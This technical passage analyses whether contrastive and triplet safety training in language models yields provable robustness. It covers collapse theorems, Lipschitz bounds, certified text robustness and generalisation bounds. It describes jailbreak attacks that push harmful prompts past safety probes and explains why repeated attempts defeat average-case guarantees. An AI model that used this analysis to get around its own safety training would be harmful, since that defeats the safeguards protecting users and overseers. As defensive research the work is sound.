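The proof depends on the fact that noise sometimes reverses a triplet. Take a harmful anchor, another harmful text and a benign text, with labels that are correct 90% of the time. The labels put the harmful text in the role of the positive and the benign text in the role of the negative with probability 0.73. With probability 0.09, they swap these roles. If g is how much farther the benign text is from the anchor than the harmful one, and the margin is 1, the expected loss from these two cases is

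0.73 · max(0, 1 − g) + 0.09 · max(0, 1 + g)

The loss is 0.82 at a separation of g = 0, 0.18 at g = 1 and 0.36 at g = 3. The mislabelled triplets make g = 1 the only optimum, because their loss increases with any further separation. Without them, every g of at least 1 would give zero loss.

This fixes only the difference between the two distances. The printed proof then sets the distance within a class to zero, but that step needs another condition. If every triplet has g = 1, all members of a class must be equally far from one another. They can meet this requirement without collapsing, but only if the class has at most D + 1 members, where D is the number of dimensions. Llama 3 8B has layers with 4,096 dimensions, so a class with more than 4,097 examples must collapse. The 10,000 harmful samples used by Simko and colleagues would be enough if their loss were a plain triplet loss.

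The theorem also averages over all the labels an example might have received. In practice each text usually keeps a single label, and a large network may fit incorrect labels. Levi and colleagues intend the noise to represent a network's limited capacity as well as ambiguous data.

In one experiment, they trained a small network on handwritten digits from 0 to 5, labelled only as odd or even. With the ordinary triplet loss, different digits with the same label ended up in overlapping clusters, and an image's nearest neighbour showed the same digit 42.0% of the time. When they used only the closest example with the same label as the positive, the clusters stayed apart and the figure rose to 65.8%.

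### Spread within classes in trained networks

Zeng (2025), in *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss*, found more varied representations within each class in networks trained with a triplet loss than in those trained with a pair loss, as expected if triplet losses tolerate spread and pair losses penalise it. The within-class variance, which is the average squared distance from the class centre, was 0.074 with the triplet loss and 0.031 with the pair loss on synthetic clusters, and 0.0059 and 0.0030 respectively on handwritten digits. Even with the triplet loss, the variance for digits was only 0.4% of the average squared distance between class centres, so each class had nearly collapsed to a point although the loss didn't require it. Zeng suggests that the two losses differ because triplets stop contributing to the loss once they satisfy it. On average, 38% of triplets were still contributing,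 compared with 65% of pairs.

A larger comparison gave less consistent results. *Variance & Greediness* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven losses on five image datasets and concluded that triplet training "consistently preserves larger within-class variance", but its measurements support this on three of the datasets. The last two columns below divide the spread by the average separation between class centres.

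| Dataset | Spread, triplet | Spread, pair | Relative spread, triplet | Relative spread, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.144 | 0.066 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.443 | 0.348 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| CARS196 | 0.386 | 0.401 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| CUB-200 | 0.357 | 0.387 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The triplet loss usually also pushed the classes farther apart. Relative to that separation, its classes were tighter on four of the five datasets. Whether triplet training "keeps more spread" therefore depends on whether spread is measured in absolute terms or relative to the distance between classes. None of these experiments involved language models or safety data.

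### Unconstrained features

The collapse theorems share a simplification called the unconstrained features model. A real network computes every representation with the same weights, so an update that moves one text also tends to move others, which makes the mathematics very hard. The theorems therefore leave out the network and treat the representation of each training example as a free variable that the optimiser can place anywhere on the sphere. Behnia and Thrampoulidis justify this on the grounds that large networks are flexible enough to map almost any set of inputs to almost any set of points.

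The resulting theorems describe where the network maps its training inputs, but not where it maps other inputs. Suppose a network maps one harmful training request to a point and one benign training request to the opposite point. If a rewording of the harmful request is not in the training data, the network could map it next to the original, next to the benign request or anywhere else without changing the training loss.

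The theorems also hold for meaningless labels, so if coin tosses decided which requests were labelled harmful or benign, the ideal arrangement would still be two opposite points. Networks can get some way towards this arrangement. Graf and colleagues found that a network trained with the supervised contrastive loss could fit its training images perfectly even after they had flipped many of the labels at random, though training took much longer and failed when they flipped more than about 80%. Collapse on the training set is therefore not evidence that a network has learned what makes a request harmful. Real networks often treat similar inputs similarly, but any guarantee about new inputs requires other assumptions.

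### How safety training departs from the theorems

The simplex result concerns distances between different examples, so it doesn't apply to circuit breakers or Representation Bending, which mainly measure how far each text's representation has moved.

The term that preserves benign behaviour works against collapse. Collapsing the representations to two opposite points would minimise a supervised contrastive loss, but it would ruin the model as an assistant, because the model needs varied benign representations to distinguish a question about cooking from one about tax. The retain term in circuit breakers, for example, favours keeping all of the benign representations' original spread.

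The triplet defence of Simko and colleagues compares benign with harmful text only through the mean of the harmful representations, so both of its hinges can be zero even when a harmful and a benign text have the same representation. For example, suppose the defence uses the published margins and plain Euclidean distance, and two harmful representations move from (600, 2500) and (−600, 2500) to (600, 0) and (−600, 0). Their mean is then (0, 0). Each is 600 from the mean and has moved 2,500, so the harmful hinge is 600 − 2500 + 1500 = −400, which counts as zero. A benign text whose representation stays at (600, 0) has a benign hinge of 0 − 600 + 500 = −100, which also counts as zero, yet it has the same representation as the first harmful text. This defence therefore does not guarantee the flat boundary that a plain triplet loss guarantees.

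All three safety methods use LoRA adapters, which restrict each weight update to a low-rank matrix. This makes it harder to defend the assumption that representations can move anywhere. The representations may still have enough freedom to reach a good arrangement, but the theorems don't establish this.

Safety training is also short. Graf and colleagues' loss was still above the theoretical minimum after 500,000 steps. Circuit breakers use only 150 steps and the triplet defence 1,100, which is fewer than two passes through its harmful samples. The final average loss may therefore be small, but it isn't zero.

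A small average hinge limits the number of failures. A harmful text whose representation hasn't moved contributes at least 1,500 to the harmful hinge, because its distance from its old position is zero. If the average hinge over the training set is 15, at most 1% of the texts can have unmoved representations. With 10,000 harmful texts, up to 100 could still have exactly the representations they had before training.

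## Does a wide gap between harmful and benign representations stop an attacker?

A wide gap alone doesn't stop an attacker. The gap is a distance between representations, but the attacker changes the input, and a small change to an input can move its representation a long way. A guarantee therefore also needs a limit on how far a representation can move for a given change in the input. Contrastive losses don't set this limit, and researchers have so far enforced a useful one only in small or weak transformers.

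### How far an input can move

Suppose training has gone almost as well as the collapse theorems allow. The centres of the harmful and benign classes are D apart, and the representation of some harmful request lies within r of the harmful centre. A detector labels each request by the centre nearest to its representation. The encoder's Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, so changing an input by ε moves its representation by at most Lε.

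After the change, the representation is at most r + Lε from its own centre. By the triangle inequality, it is at least D − r − Lε from the other one. The label can't change while the first number is smaller than the second, which is the case whenever

ε < (D/2 − r)/L

If the centres are opposite unit vectors, D is 2. With r = 0.1 and L = 1, every change smaller than 0.9 is safe. With L = 50, the safe distance shrinks to 0.018, even if the training data has exactly the same representations in both cases.

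Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, derived a guarantee of this kind for image classifiers that compare a new picture with class centres. In place of D/2 − r they use the exact distance from the representation g to the boundary between the two nearest centres, c₁ and c₂:

(‖g − c₂‖² − ‖g − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖)

The printed theorem also squares the distance in the denominator, which must be a slip, because the result would not be a length. If g lies 0.1 from its own centre towards the other centre, the corrected formula gives (3.61 − 0.01)/4 = 0.9, as before. If g lies 0.1 to the side, it gives 1.0. The worst case over all positions within r of the centre is therefore D/2 − r.

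This setting favours the defender because a simple rule turns the representation into a decision, whereas circuit breakers and the triplet defence have no such rule.

### Multiplying every representation by ten

Multiplying every representation by ten widens the gap but doesn't change the safe distance. The centres are now 20 apart and the harmful request lies within 1 of its centre, but the encoder also stretches every input change ten times as much, so L rises from 1 to 10. The safe distance is (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9, as before.

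A large margin therefore does not by itself show that a model is robust. The triplet defence of Simko and colleagues uses margins of 500 and 1,500, measured in the units of the model's internal vectors. We can't tell what these margins imply for robustness without knowing how far those vectors move when the input changes. The Lipschitz constant L bounds this movement per unit of input change. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) relies on the same dependence on scale when it considers only networks with L = 1, since any network with a finite L is a rescaled version of one of these.

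The softmax losses prevent this kind of inflation by fixing the length of every representation at one. This caps D at 2 but does not limit L.

### Why contrastive losses leave L free

A contrastive loss depends only on where the encoder puts the training examples, while L also depends on how the encoder behaves between them. Suppose inputs are single numbers, with a harmful training example at 1 and a benign one at −1. One encoder leaves every number unchanged. Another outputs −1 for everything up to 0.96, rises linearly to 1 between 0.96 and 1, and stays at 1 after that. Both put the harmful example at 1 and the benign one at −1, so any contrastive loss is the same for both, but L is 1 for the first and 50 for the second. An attacker has to move the harmful example by 1 to change its label under the first encoder, but only by 0.02 under the second.

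Under the second encoder, the benign example is 1.98 from the boundary, but the formula guarantees only 0.02 for it too. The formula uses the steepest slope anywhere, so it can badly underestimate how safe a particular input is. A local Lipschitz constant, which covers only the neighbourhood of one input, gives a better estimate when it can be computed.

Separation can even force L upwards. If a harmful and a benign training example are a distance s apart as inputs, and their representations must be at least D − 2r apart, then L is at least (D − 2r)/s. Substituting this into the formula limits the safe distance to s/2, however large D is. This limit is small when the two inputs are close together, as they often are with hard negatives. For example, if they are 0.1 apart, with D = 2 and r = 0.1, then L is at least 18 and the safe distance is at most 0.05.

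Experiments with image models also give little reason to expect robustness as a by-product of contrastive training. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) compares contrastive training without labels to ordinary supervised training. A contrastive model that classified 92.7% of clean images correctly was right on only 8.3% to 26.8% under various attacks. The paper attributes this to weak separation between classes. On CIFAR-10, the distance between classes was 1.19 times the distance within them for the contrastive model and 1.98 times for the supervised one. That explanation doesn't establish whether better separation would have been enough to make the model robust.

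### How far apart are two texts?

The formula also needs a measure of how far an input has moved. Euclidean distance between pixel values works reasonably well for images, because an attacker can alter every pixel slightly without a viewer noticing. Text has no equivalent, because an attacker either replaces a word or leaves it alone, and replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a request.

One option is to measure distance between the input vectors. Replacing a word then moves the input by the distance between the two words' vectors. If the nearest alternative is 0.5 away and the safe distance is 0.018, the guarantee covers no text other than the original. It would still cover attacks that change the embeddings directly, but only changes within 0.018. Euclidean distance also can't measure the effect of inserting a word, because it only compares lists of equal length and an insertion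 changes the number of vectors.

The other option is to count edits. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) presents it as a proper metric for text, to which the usual norms don't directly apply. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, worked out Lipschitz constants in this metric for small convolutional classifiers that read text character by character. Their constant is the product of one factor per layer and one for the character vectors. The character factor is at least the largest distance between any two characters' vectors, since a single edit can replace any character with any other. Dividing the gap between the top two class scores by the constant and rounding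 down gives the number of edits that are guaranteed not to change the prediction, so there is no guarantee for even one edit when the gap is smaller than the constant.

Their best model for AG-News, a collection of news articles, had an accuracy of 74.8%. The method proved that 38.8% of the articles would keep their correct label after any single edit, and 13.9% after any two. Trying every possible single edit showed that the true figure for one edit was 62.1%, so the Lipschitz bound missed many articles that were safe.

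The results depended heavily on the training method. On SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, ordinary training gave 86% to 89% accuracy, but the constants were between 129 and 2,850 and no sentences could be certified. Forcing the constant down to 1 let the researchers certify 7% to 11% of sentences, but accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%, compared with 55.7% for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

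Jailbreaks often add or rewrite whole sentences, which takes hundreds of edits. The method also doesn't yet cover transformers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and that a guarantee would also need a constant for the tokeniser, which groups characters before the model processes them.

### Lipschitz constants of transformers

The obstacle is attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a text by taking a weighted average of the vectors at those positions. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between transformed versions of the vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Dot products grow with the square of the vectors' length, so when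 the vectors are long, a tiny change can switch nearly all the weight from one token to another. Kim and colleagues proposed a variant with a finite constant. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, the bound for that variant still depends on the length of the text, though not on the size of the inputs.

Real models contain normalisation layers that keep the inputs to attention within a fixed radius, so each attention layer has a finite Lipschitz constant. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved that within such a radius the constant grows at most like √n, where n is the number of tokens, and that some inputs produce this growth.

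They then measured local constants on passages of up to 100 tokens. In BERT and an untrained GPT-2, two older language models, the constants grew roughly like n^(1/4) on ordinary text and like √n on inputs built to be difficult. Going from 6 tokens to 96 would double the constant on ordinary text and quadruple it on the difficult inputs. In the trained GPT-2, growth was sometimes even faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had longer vectors. This matters for safety because an attacker chooses both the length and the content of a prompt.

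*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov et al., 2025) derives a local bound that also accounts for the attention weights. Its softmax term is small when a token puts almost all its weight on one other token or spreads it evenly over many, and largest when it splits the weight equally between two. A training penalty based on this term made image models less sensitive to input changes and improved their results under attack. The penalty lowers the constant but doesn't guarantee any particular value.

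Each layer adds its update to its input, so an update with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can give the layer a constant of 2. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) explains that the upper bound for the whole network is the product of the bounds for its blocks, so it grows with depth. For 32 blocks with a constant of 2 each, the bound is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. With D = 2 and r = 0.1, the safe distance would be 0.0000000002. The network's true constant may be far smaller, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for networks in general.

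### Training with an enforced bound

Developers can design and train a network to keep L below a chosen value, rather than measuring L afterwards. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues did this for transformers with up to 145 million parameters in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). They removed the normalisation layers, shrank the dot products inside attention, and replaced each layer's sum of the old vector and the update with a weighted average of the two. After every training step, they also limited how much each weight matrix could stretch a vector.

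The table shows how well several models of this size predict the next token in internet text. LipsFormer is an earlier design that replaces the parts of a transformer with Lipschitz counterparts but doesn't constrain the weights during training.

| Model | Upper bound on L | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% |
| Newhouse and colleagues, tightest constraint | 10 | 21.2% |
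| Newhouse and colleagues, looser constraint | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Newhouse and colleagues, loosest constraint | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last model also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a meaningful safe distance. A bound of 10 would be small enough, but achieving it reduced the model's accuracy by almost half.

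The larger bounds are probably very loose, because they multiply worst cases that may never occur together. In a sample of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. This suggests that its internal values generally stay small, but a proof also has to cover inputs outside the sample.

Results were better on easier tasks. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound on L below 2. Newhouse and colleagues also compared two simple image networks, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, that both classified about 45% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The network with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly as the attacks grew stronger. Controlling L therefore seems to help, but it is hard to do in a capable language model.

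*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* describes a newer architecture with a proven Lipschitz constant of 1, but only for changes to the token being processed while the rest of the text stays fixed. The constant for changes to the rest of the text is finite but not necessarily 1, and someone who writes the whole prompt can make both kinds of change.

### Su and colleagues' test on image networks

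If L is large or unknown, the formula can't prove that an input is safe, but this doesn't mean an attack exists. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, looked for attacks on networks whose training images had already settled into the ideal arrangement, with each class collapsed and the class centres forming a simplex. They trained VGG and ResNet18 image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and repeated the work on a ten-class subset of larger photographs. They used cross-entropy rather than a contrastive loss, but the ideal arrangement is the same for both.

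The attacks on CIFAR images could either change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range or change the whole image by a Euclidean distance of at most 128/255, about 0.5. As a control, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255.

Random noise barely changed the arrangement of the representations. Under attack, however, accuracy fell to almost zero, images of the same class no longer shared a representation, and the class centres no longer formed a simplex. The images came from the training set, so the failure was due entirely to the attack and not to unfamiliar inputs.

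In a second experiment, Su and colleagues designed each attack to push an image towards the next class on the list. All the attacks succeeded. The attacked representations mostly pointed in nearly the same direction as the centre of the target class, although they varied more in length and were less tightly clustered than clean ones. In CIFAR-10, the centres of different classes are 96 degrees apart, so an almost invisible change to the picture moved its representation across the widest gap that ten classes allow. The researchers call this "cluster leaping".

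They then repeated the training using adversarial training, which replaces clean images with attacked ones and generates new attacks against the network as it learns. The clean images again formed a simplex, and this time the attacked training images did too, with somewhat more spread. The two simplices coincided, and assigning each image to the nearest class centre now worked under attack as well.

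Both kinds of training thus produce a simplex on clean images, but only one of the resulting networks withstands the attacks. A developer who measures only the clean representations can't tell from the simplex whether a network withstands them.

A simplex isn't necessary for robustness either. TRADES, another robust training method, penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked versions of an image. It produced robust networks without a simplex, and the spread within classes was about ten times as large as after adversarial training.

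When the researchers classified attacked images by the nearest class centre in an early layer of the ordinary networks, instead of the last layer, accuracy was about 40%. The clean and attacked images had similar representations in the early layer and diverged only later. This is weak evidence for defences that act on a model's middle layers, because the attacks aimed to change the final output. An attacker who knew that a defence relied on an early layer could target that layer instead.

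### A probe that fails under attack

In September 2026, Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu reported a similar failure in a language model in *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure*. They studied DSQwen2-14B, an open-weight reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that labels a prompt harmful or benign from the representation of its last token. They used 500 training prompts of each kind, none of which were attacks, then froze the probes and tested them on 100 new prompts of each kind.

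Without an attack, the probes were almost perfect in nearly every layer. Under attack, they still classified almost all benign prompts correctly, but in most later layers they placed nearly all the harmful ones on the benign side of the boundary. Probes trained on representations compressed to 64 dimensions showed the same pattern, so it wasn't an artefact of fitting a classifier in a space with thousands of dimensions.

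The attacker in this experiment uses only text and has no access to the weights or activations, but the attack requires more control over the prompt than a standard hosted service usually gives. On a separate set of 400 harmful requests, the share of unsafe final answers rose from 50% without an attack to 94% under the stronger version of the attack. The attack adds a lot of text, so a guarantee for small changes to a prompt would not cover it.

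The experiment shows that near-perfect separation on ordinary prompts can disappear under attack, but it doesn't test a contrastive safety defence, because DSQwen2-14B had not undergone that training. The model may also have kept some trace of the difference even though the frozen probe failed. The attack may have moved harmful prompts past the old boundary while leaving them distinguishable from benign ones in some other direction, which a new probe trained on attacked prompts might find.

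Zhou and colleagues also trained the model on attacked prompts paired with appropriate answers, then fitted new probes on ordinary prompts, as before. Under attack, these probes did better than chance on harmful prompts in many middle and later layers, but their results remained unstable against the stronger attack. The model's answers often improved more clearly than the probes did. Under the stronger attack, the share of safe final answers rose from 6.5% to between 57% and 100%, depending on the training method.

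## What has been proved about inputs outside the training set?

Theorists have proved that a low contrastive loss limits a simple classifier's errors on new inputs if those inputs come from the same source as the training data. A later theorem extends this result to attacked inputs, but developers need to know the worst loss an attacker could cause within a stated set of changes. The theorem also adds an error term for limited training data, which becomes enormous for a network as large as a language model.

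### Latent classes and the mean classifier

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) set up the framework that much of the later theory uses. They assume that every input belongs to a latent class, a category that exists in the data whether or not anyone has labelled it.

1. Pick a class at random and draw two inputs from it independently, an anchor x and a positive x⁺.
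2. Pick a second class at random, in the same way, and draw a negative x⁻ from it.
3. Compute ℓ(f(x)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻))), where f(x) is the representation of x.

The function ℓ can be the hinge loss, ℓ(v) = max(0, 1 − v). It is zero when the anchor's dot product with the positive exceeds its dot product with the negative by at least 1. The contrastive loss L is the average of ℓ over all such examples.

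Because the data are unlabelled, the second class may be the same as the first, which makes the "negative" another positive. The probability of this collision is τ, which is 0.5 for two equally common classes.

The framework measures a representation by how well a simple rule, the mean classifier, can use it to tell two different classes apart. The mean classifier averages the representations of each class and assigns a new input x to the class whose mean has the larger dot product with f(x). Its average loss S uses the same function ℓ, with the two class means replacing the individual positive and negative.

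### From contrastive loss to classification errors

The bound follows from three observations.

- Fix an anchor x and average over the positives and negatives. Because ℓ is convex, the average of ℓ is at least ℓ of the average (Jensen's inequality again), which is ℓ(f(x)·(μ⁺ − μ⁻)), where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the class means.
- With probability τ the two classes are the same. The means then cancel and the value is ℓ(0).
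- With probability 1 − τ the classes differ, and the average value is S.

Together these give L ≥ τ·ℓ(0) + (1 − τ)·S, or

S ≤ (L − τ·ℓ(0)) / (1 − τ)

Suppose there are two equally common classes and the loss is the hinge loss, so τ = 0.5 and ℓ(0) = 1. If the contrastive loss is 0.55, the mean classifier's loss is at most (0.55 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.1. Every misclassified input has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the classifier gets at most 10% of inputs wrong. At a contrastive loss of 0.75, the bound rises to 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

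Safety datasets come with labels, so developers can always take each negative example from the other class. Then τ is 0 and the bound is S ≤ L.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose an encoder places the harmful texts at (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the benign ones at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the mean classifier separates the classes with zero loss. But the contrastive loss is 2.25, because the dot products also depend on the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the class. The bound on S is then 3.5. An encoder that maps every text to the origin has a contrastive loss of only 1, so minimising the loss would favour this useless encoder over the perfect one. Using labels to avoid collisions wouldn't change this, since the two losses would then be 1.75 and 1. Arora and colleagues use a similar example to show that contrastive learning doesn't always pick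 the best available representation.

In their experiments, they treated 3,029 Wikipedia articles as classes and individual sentences as inputs. For two randomly chosen articles, the mean classifier assigned 97.7% of sentences to the right one, and 96.9% when it computed each mean from only five labelled sentences. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, the figures were 92.0% and 90.6%.

More recent work relates the contrastive and classification losses more tightly. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) bounds the classification loss from below as well as from above, again assuming that the two members of a positive pair are independent given the class. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) relates the gap between the contrastive loss and its minimum to the gap between performance on the later task and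 its optimum.

Neither these results nor the collapse theorems directly cover circuit breakers or the triplet defence, whose losses mostly compare a text's new representation with its old one.

### The allowance for limited data

L is an average over all the data that the source could ever produce, but developers only see a sample of M training examples. Arora and colleagues therefore add a sampling term. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, the encoder f̂ that minimises the training loss satisfies

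S(f̂) ≤ (L(f) − τ)/(1 − τ) + G/(1 − τ)

for every encoder f that the training could have chosen, when ℓ(0) = 1. Up to a constant factor, G is

R·C/M + R²·√(log(1/δ)/M)

where R is the largest length a representation can have. C is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available encoders can match random plus and minus signs on the training data. The second part is harmless. With R = 1, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, it is about 0.017. The first part depends on the network. Graf and colleagues' networks could fit training images with largely random labels, so C can be very large for flexible networks, and the term then only becomes small with a vast amount of data.

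*Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) describes how theorists have reduced such terms. Early bounds for neural networks grew exponentially with depth, while later ones grew only with its square root. An earlier analysis of contrastive learning gave a bound that grew in proportion to the number of negatives per anchor.

For triplet losses, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability and Generalization of Triplet Learning*, bounded the gap between the training loss and the loss on new triplets without measuring the complexity of the network. A training method is γ-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the loss on any triplet by at most γ. When γ is small, the method can't have memorised its training data, so the loss on new triplets should be close to the training loss. They proved that for stochastic gradient descent,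 the standard way to train networks, the gap shrinks roughly like log(n)/√n, where n is the number of examples of each class.

That rate requires a loss that is smooth and convex in the model's parameters, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Deep networks don't meet this requirement. Chen and colleagues' worked example is a linear model with a logistic function in place of the hinge. *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) extends triplet theory from linear models to kernel methods, which are more flexible but still far simpler than deep networks, and leaves neural networks to future work.

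The constants are also large. Chen and colleagues' general theorem assumes a ceiling on the expected loss of any triplet. With 10,000 examples of each class, as in the triplet defence, and 95% confidence, the allowed gap between training loss and true loss is about 1.3 times this ceiling, even if γ is zero. Because the gap exceeds the ceiling, the bound rules out almost nothing. Reducing the gap to a tenth of the ceiling would take about 1.7 million examples of each class.

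### Equal losses with different accuracy

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic objection in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*. Many theorems use the value of the contrastive loss and the way positive pairs arise to predict later performance. They leave out the model's inductive bias, the tendency of a particular architecture and training method to prefer some solutions over others. Saunshi also co-wrote the 2019 paper.

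Their main example uses strings of +1s and −1s in which the first few values determine the label. To make a positive pair, they take one string twice and shrink all the later values by a random factor each time. This doesn't force an encoder to ignore the later values, although it looks helpful for that purpose, because the shrinking preserves their signs. An encoder can still identify each string and place it anywhere, since the contrastive loss only requires two versions of the same string to be close together and different strings to be far apart.

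| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal encoder, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Spurious encoder, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Same network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The first two encoders both reach the minimum loss, yet one is perfectly accurate and the other is no better than guessing. Among the trained encoders, the linear one has the highest loss but is the most accurate, because it isn't flexible enough to find the spurious solution. More data wouldn't remove the problem, since these are losses on the whole distribution, not a sample.

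Saunshi and colleagues proved that if versions of different inputs never coincide and the representation has few dimensions compared with the number of inputs, then for any encoder there is another with an equal or lower loss and nearly random accuracy. Ordinary image training seems close to this case. They trained a network to tell which of 5,000 pictures of the same class an altered picture came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. On news articles, an encoder that ignores word order reached about 90% accuracy in all their tests, while a transformer sometimes did much worse at a similar or lower loss.

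How much this objection matters for safety training depends on how the positives are chosen. If they are other texts with the same label, an encoder can't ignore the label and still reach the minimum loss over the whole distribution, so the 2019 bound still holds. If they are only rewordings of the same request, the objection applies in full. In both cases, training controls the loss only on a finite sample.

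Some theories account for the model's inductive bias. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, showed that an encoder of limited capacity recovers groupings that suit its architecture and ignores others. Whether this helps or harms safety depends on whether "harmful" is one of the groupings the architecture favours. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about geometry. When the training pairs aren't diverse enough, the contrastive loss fails to recover the data's underlying structure, however much data there is, unless the architecture supplies the missing constraint.

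### Why an average doesn't survive repeated attempts

Even a perfect average bound covers only inputs that arrive at random. An attacker can keep trying. If each variant of a prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n variants succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the model has an average failure rate of 0.1%, so one variant in 1,000 gets past it. An attacker who tries 5,000 variants succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%, and about 700 attempts give an even chance. With the 10% error rate from the earlier example, 44 attempts give a 99% chance. Keeping the attacker's chance below 1% over 5,000 attempts would require a failure rate of about one in 500,000.

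Real attempts aren't independent. If a model resists every variant of some requests and fails often on others, repeated attempts help less than the formula suggests. But attackers also learn from their failures, which makes their search faster than random sampling. Attackers with the weights can also speed it up by calculating which changes bring a prompt closer to success.

A useful bound therefore has to put the attacker inside the average.

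### Zou and Liu's theorem

Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, did this for the 2019 framework. (Xin Zou is not the Zou who led the work on circuit breakers.) They give every input x a neighbourhood U(x), the set of inputs that the attacker may use in its place. For images this could be every picture that differs from x by at most ε. They then replace the contrastive loss with

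L* = average of [ max over x′ in U(x) of ℓ(f(x′)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻))) ]

For each training example, the attacker replaces the anchor with the x′ in its neighbourhood that gives the highest loss, and leaves the positive and the negative unchanged. Similarly, S* is the mean classifier's average loss when the attacker replaces each test input with the point in its neighbourhood that gives the highest loss.

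The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample,

S*(f̂) ≤ (L*(f) − τ·ℓ(0))/(1 − τ) + G*/(1 − τ)

for every available encoder f. Here f̂ is the encoder that minimises the worst-case loss on the training sample, and G* is a new sampling term.

The proof adds one step. In L*, the attacker picks x′ after seeing the particular positive and negative. This attacker is at least as powerful as one who must pick a single x′ to use against the class means, so the worst-case loss of the mean classifier can't be larger. If the two classes coincide, the means cancel for every x′ and the loss is ℓ(0), as before.

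The result rests on the following assumptions.

- ℓ is convex and never exceeds some fixed number.
- Positive pairs are independent draws from the same latent class, and the training examples are independent of one another.
- The test inputs come from the same classes, with the same distributions, as the training inputs.
- The test attacker is limited to the same neighbourhoods U(x) as the attacker in training.
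- Training finds the exact worst x′ for each example and the encoder with the lowest resulting loss.

The last assumption can be relaxed a little. The bound also holds for an encoder that isn't the best one, if its worst-case loss is known and the sampling term covers the gap between the sample and the full distribution.

With the earlier numbers and no sampling term, a worst-case loss of 0.55 gives S* ≤ 0.1. This is much stronger than the same bound for ordinary inputs, because it means that for at least 90% of new requests, no member of the neighbourhood fools the mean classifier. For those requests, 5,000 attempts within U(x) achieve no more than one well-chosen attempt. The bound is still an average over requests, so an attacker who doesn't care which harmful request succeeds can look for one in the remaining 10% or less.

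### The sampling term for a deep network

Zou and Liu also worked out G* for linear encoders and for fully connected networks, when U(x) is a ball of radius ε around x. For a network with d layers, its main part is, up to a constant,

K·√(d·W/M)

where W is the number of weights and M the number of training examples. K contains the square of the product of the layers' size limits, with the size of a layer measured as the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The attack radius ε enters through K too, so stronger attacks require more data.

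A network with 32 layers of 4,096 units each has about 537 million weights. Its depth and width are about those of Llama 3 8B, although a transformer has a different structure. With 10,000 examples and K equal to 1, the term is about 1,300, but a bound on S* has to be below 1 to be useful. K would also be much larger than 1, because even a size limit of 2 on every layer would give it a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. That limit is unrealistically strict, since a layer that merely copied its 4,096 inputs would have size 64.

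Zou and Liu acknowledge that the bound becomes vacuous without limits on the weights, because networks with unrestricted weights can fit any labels. This kind of proof has the same problem as the Lipschitz argument, which also multiplies one factor per layer.

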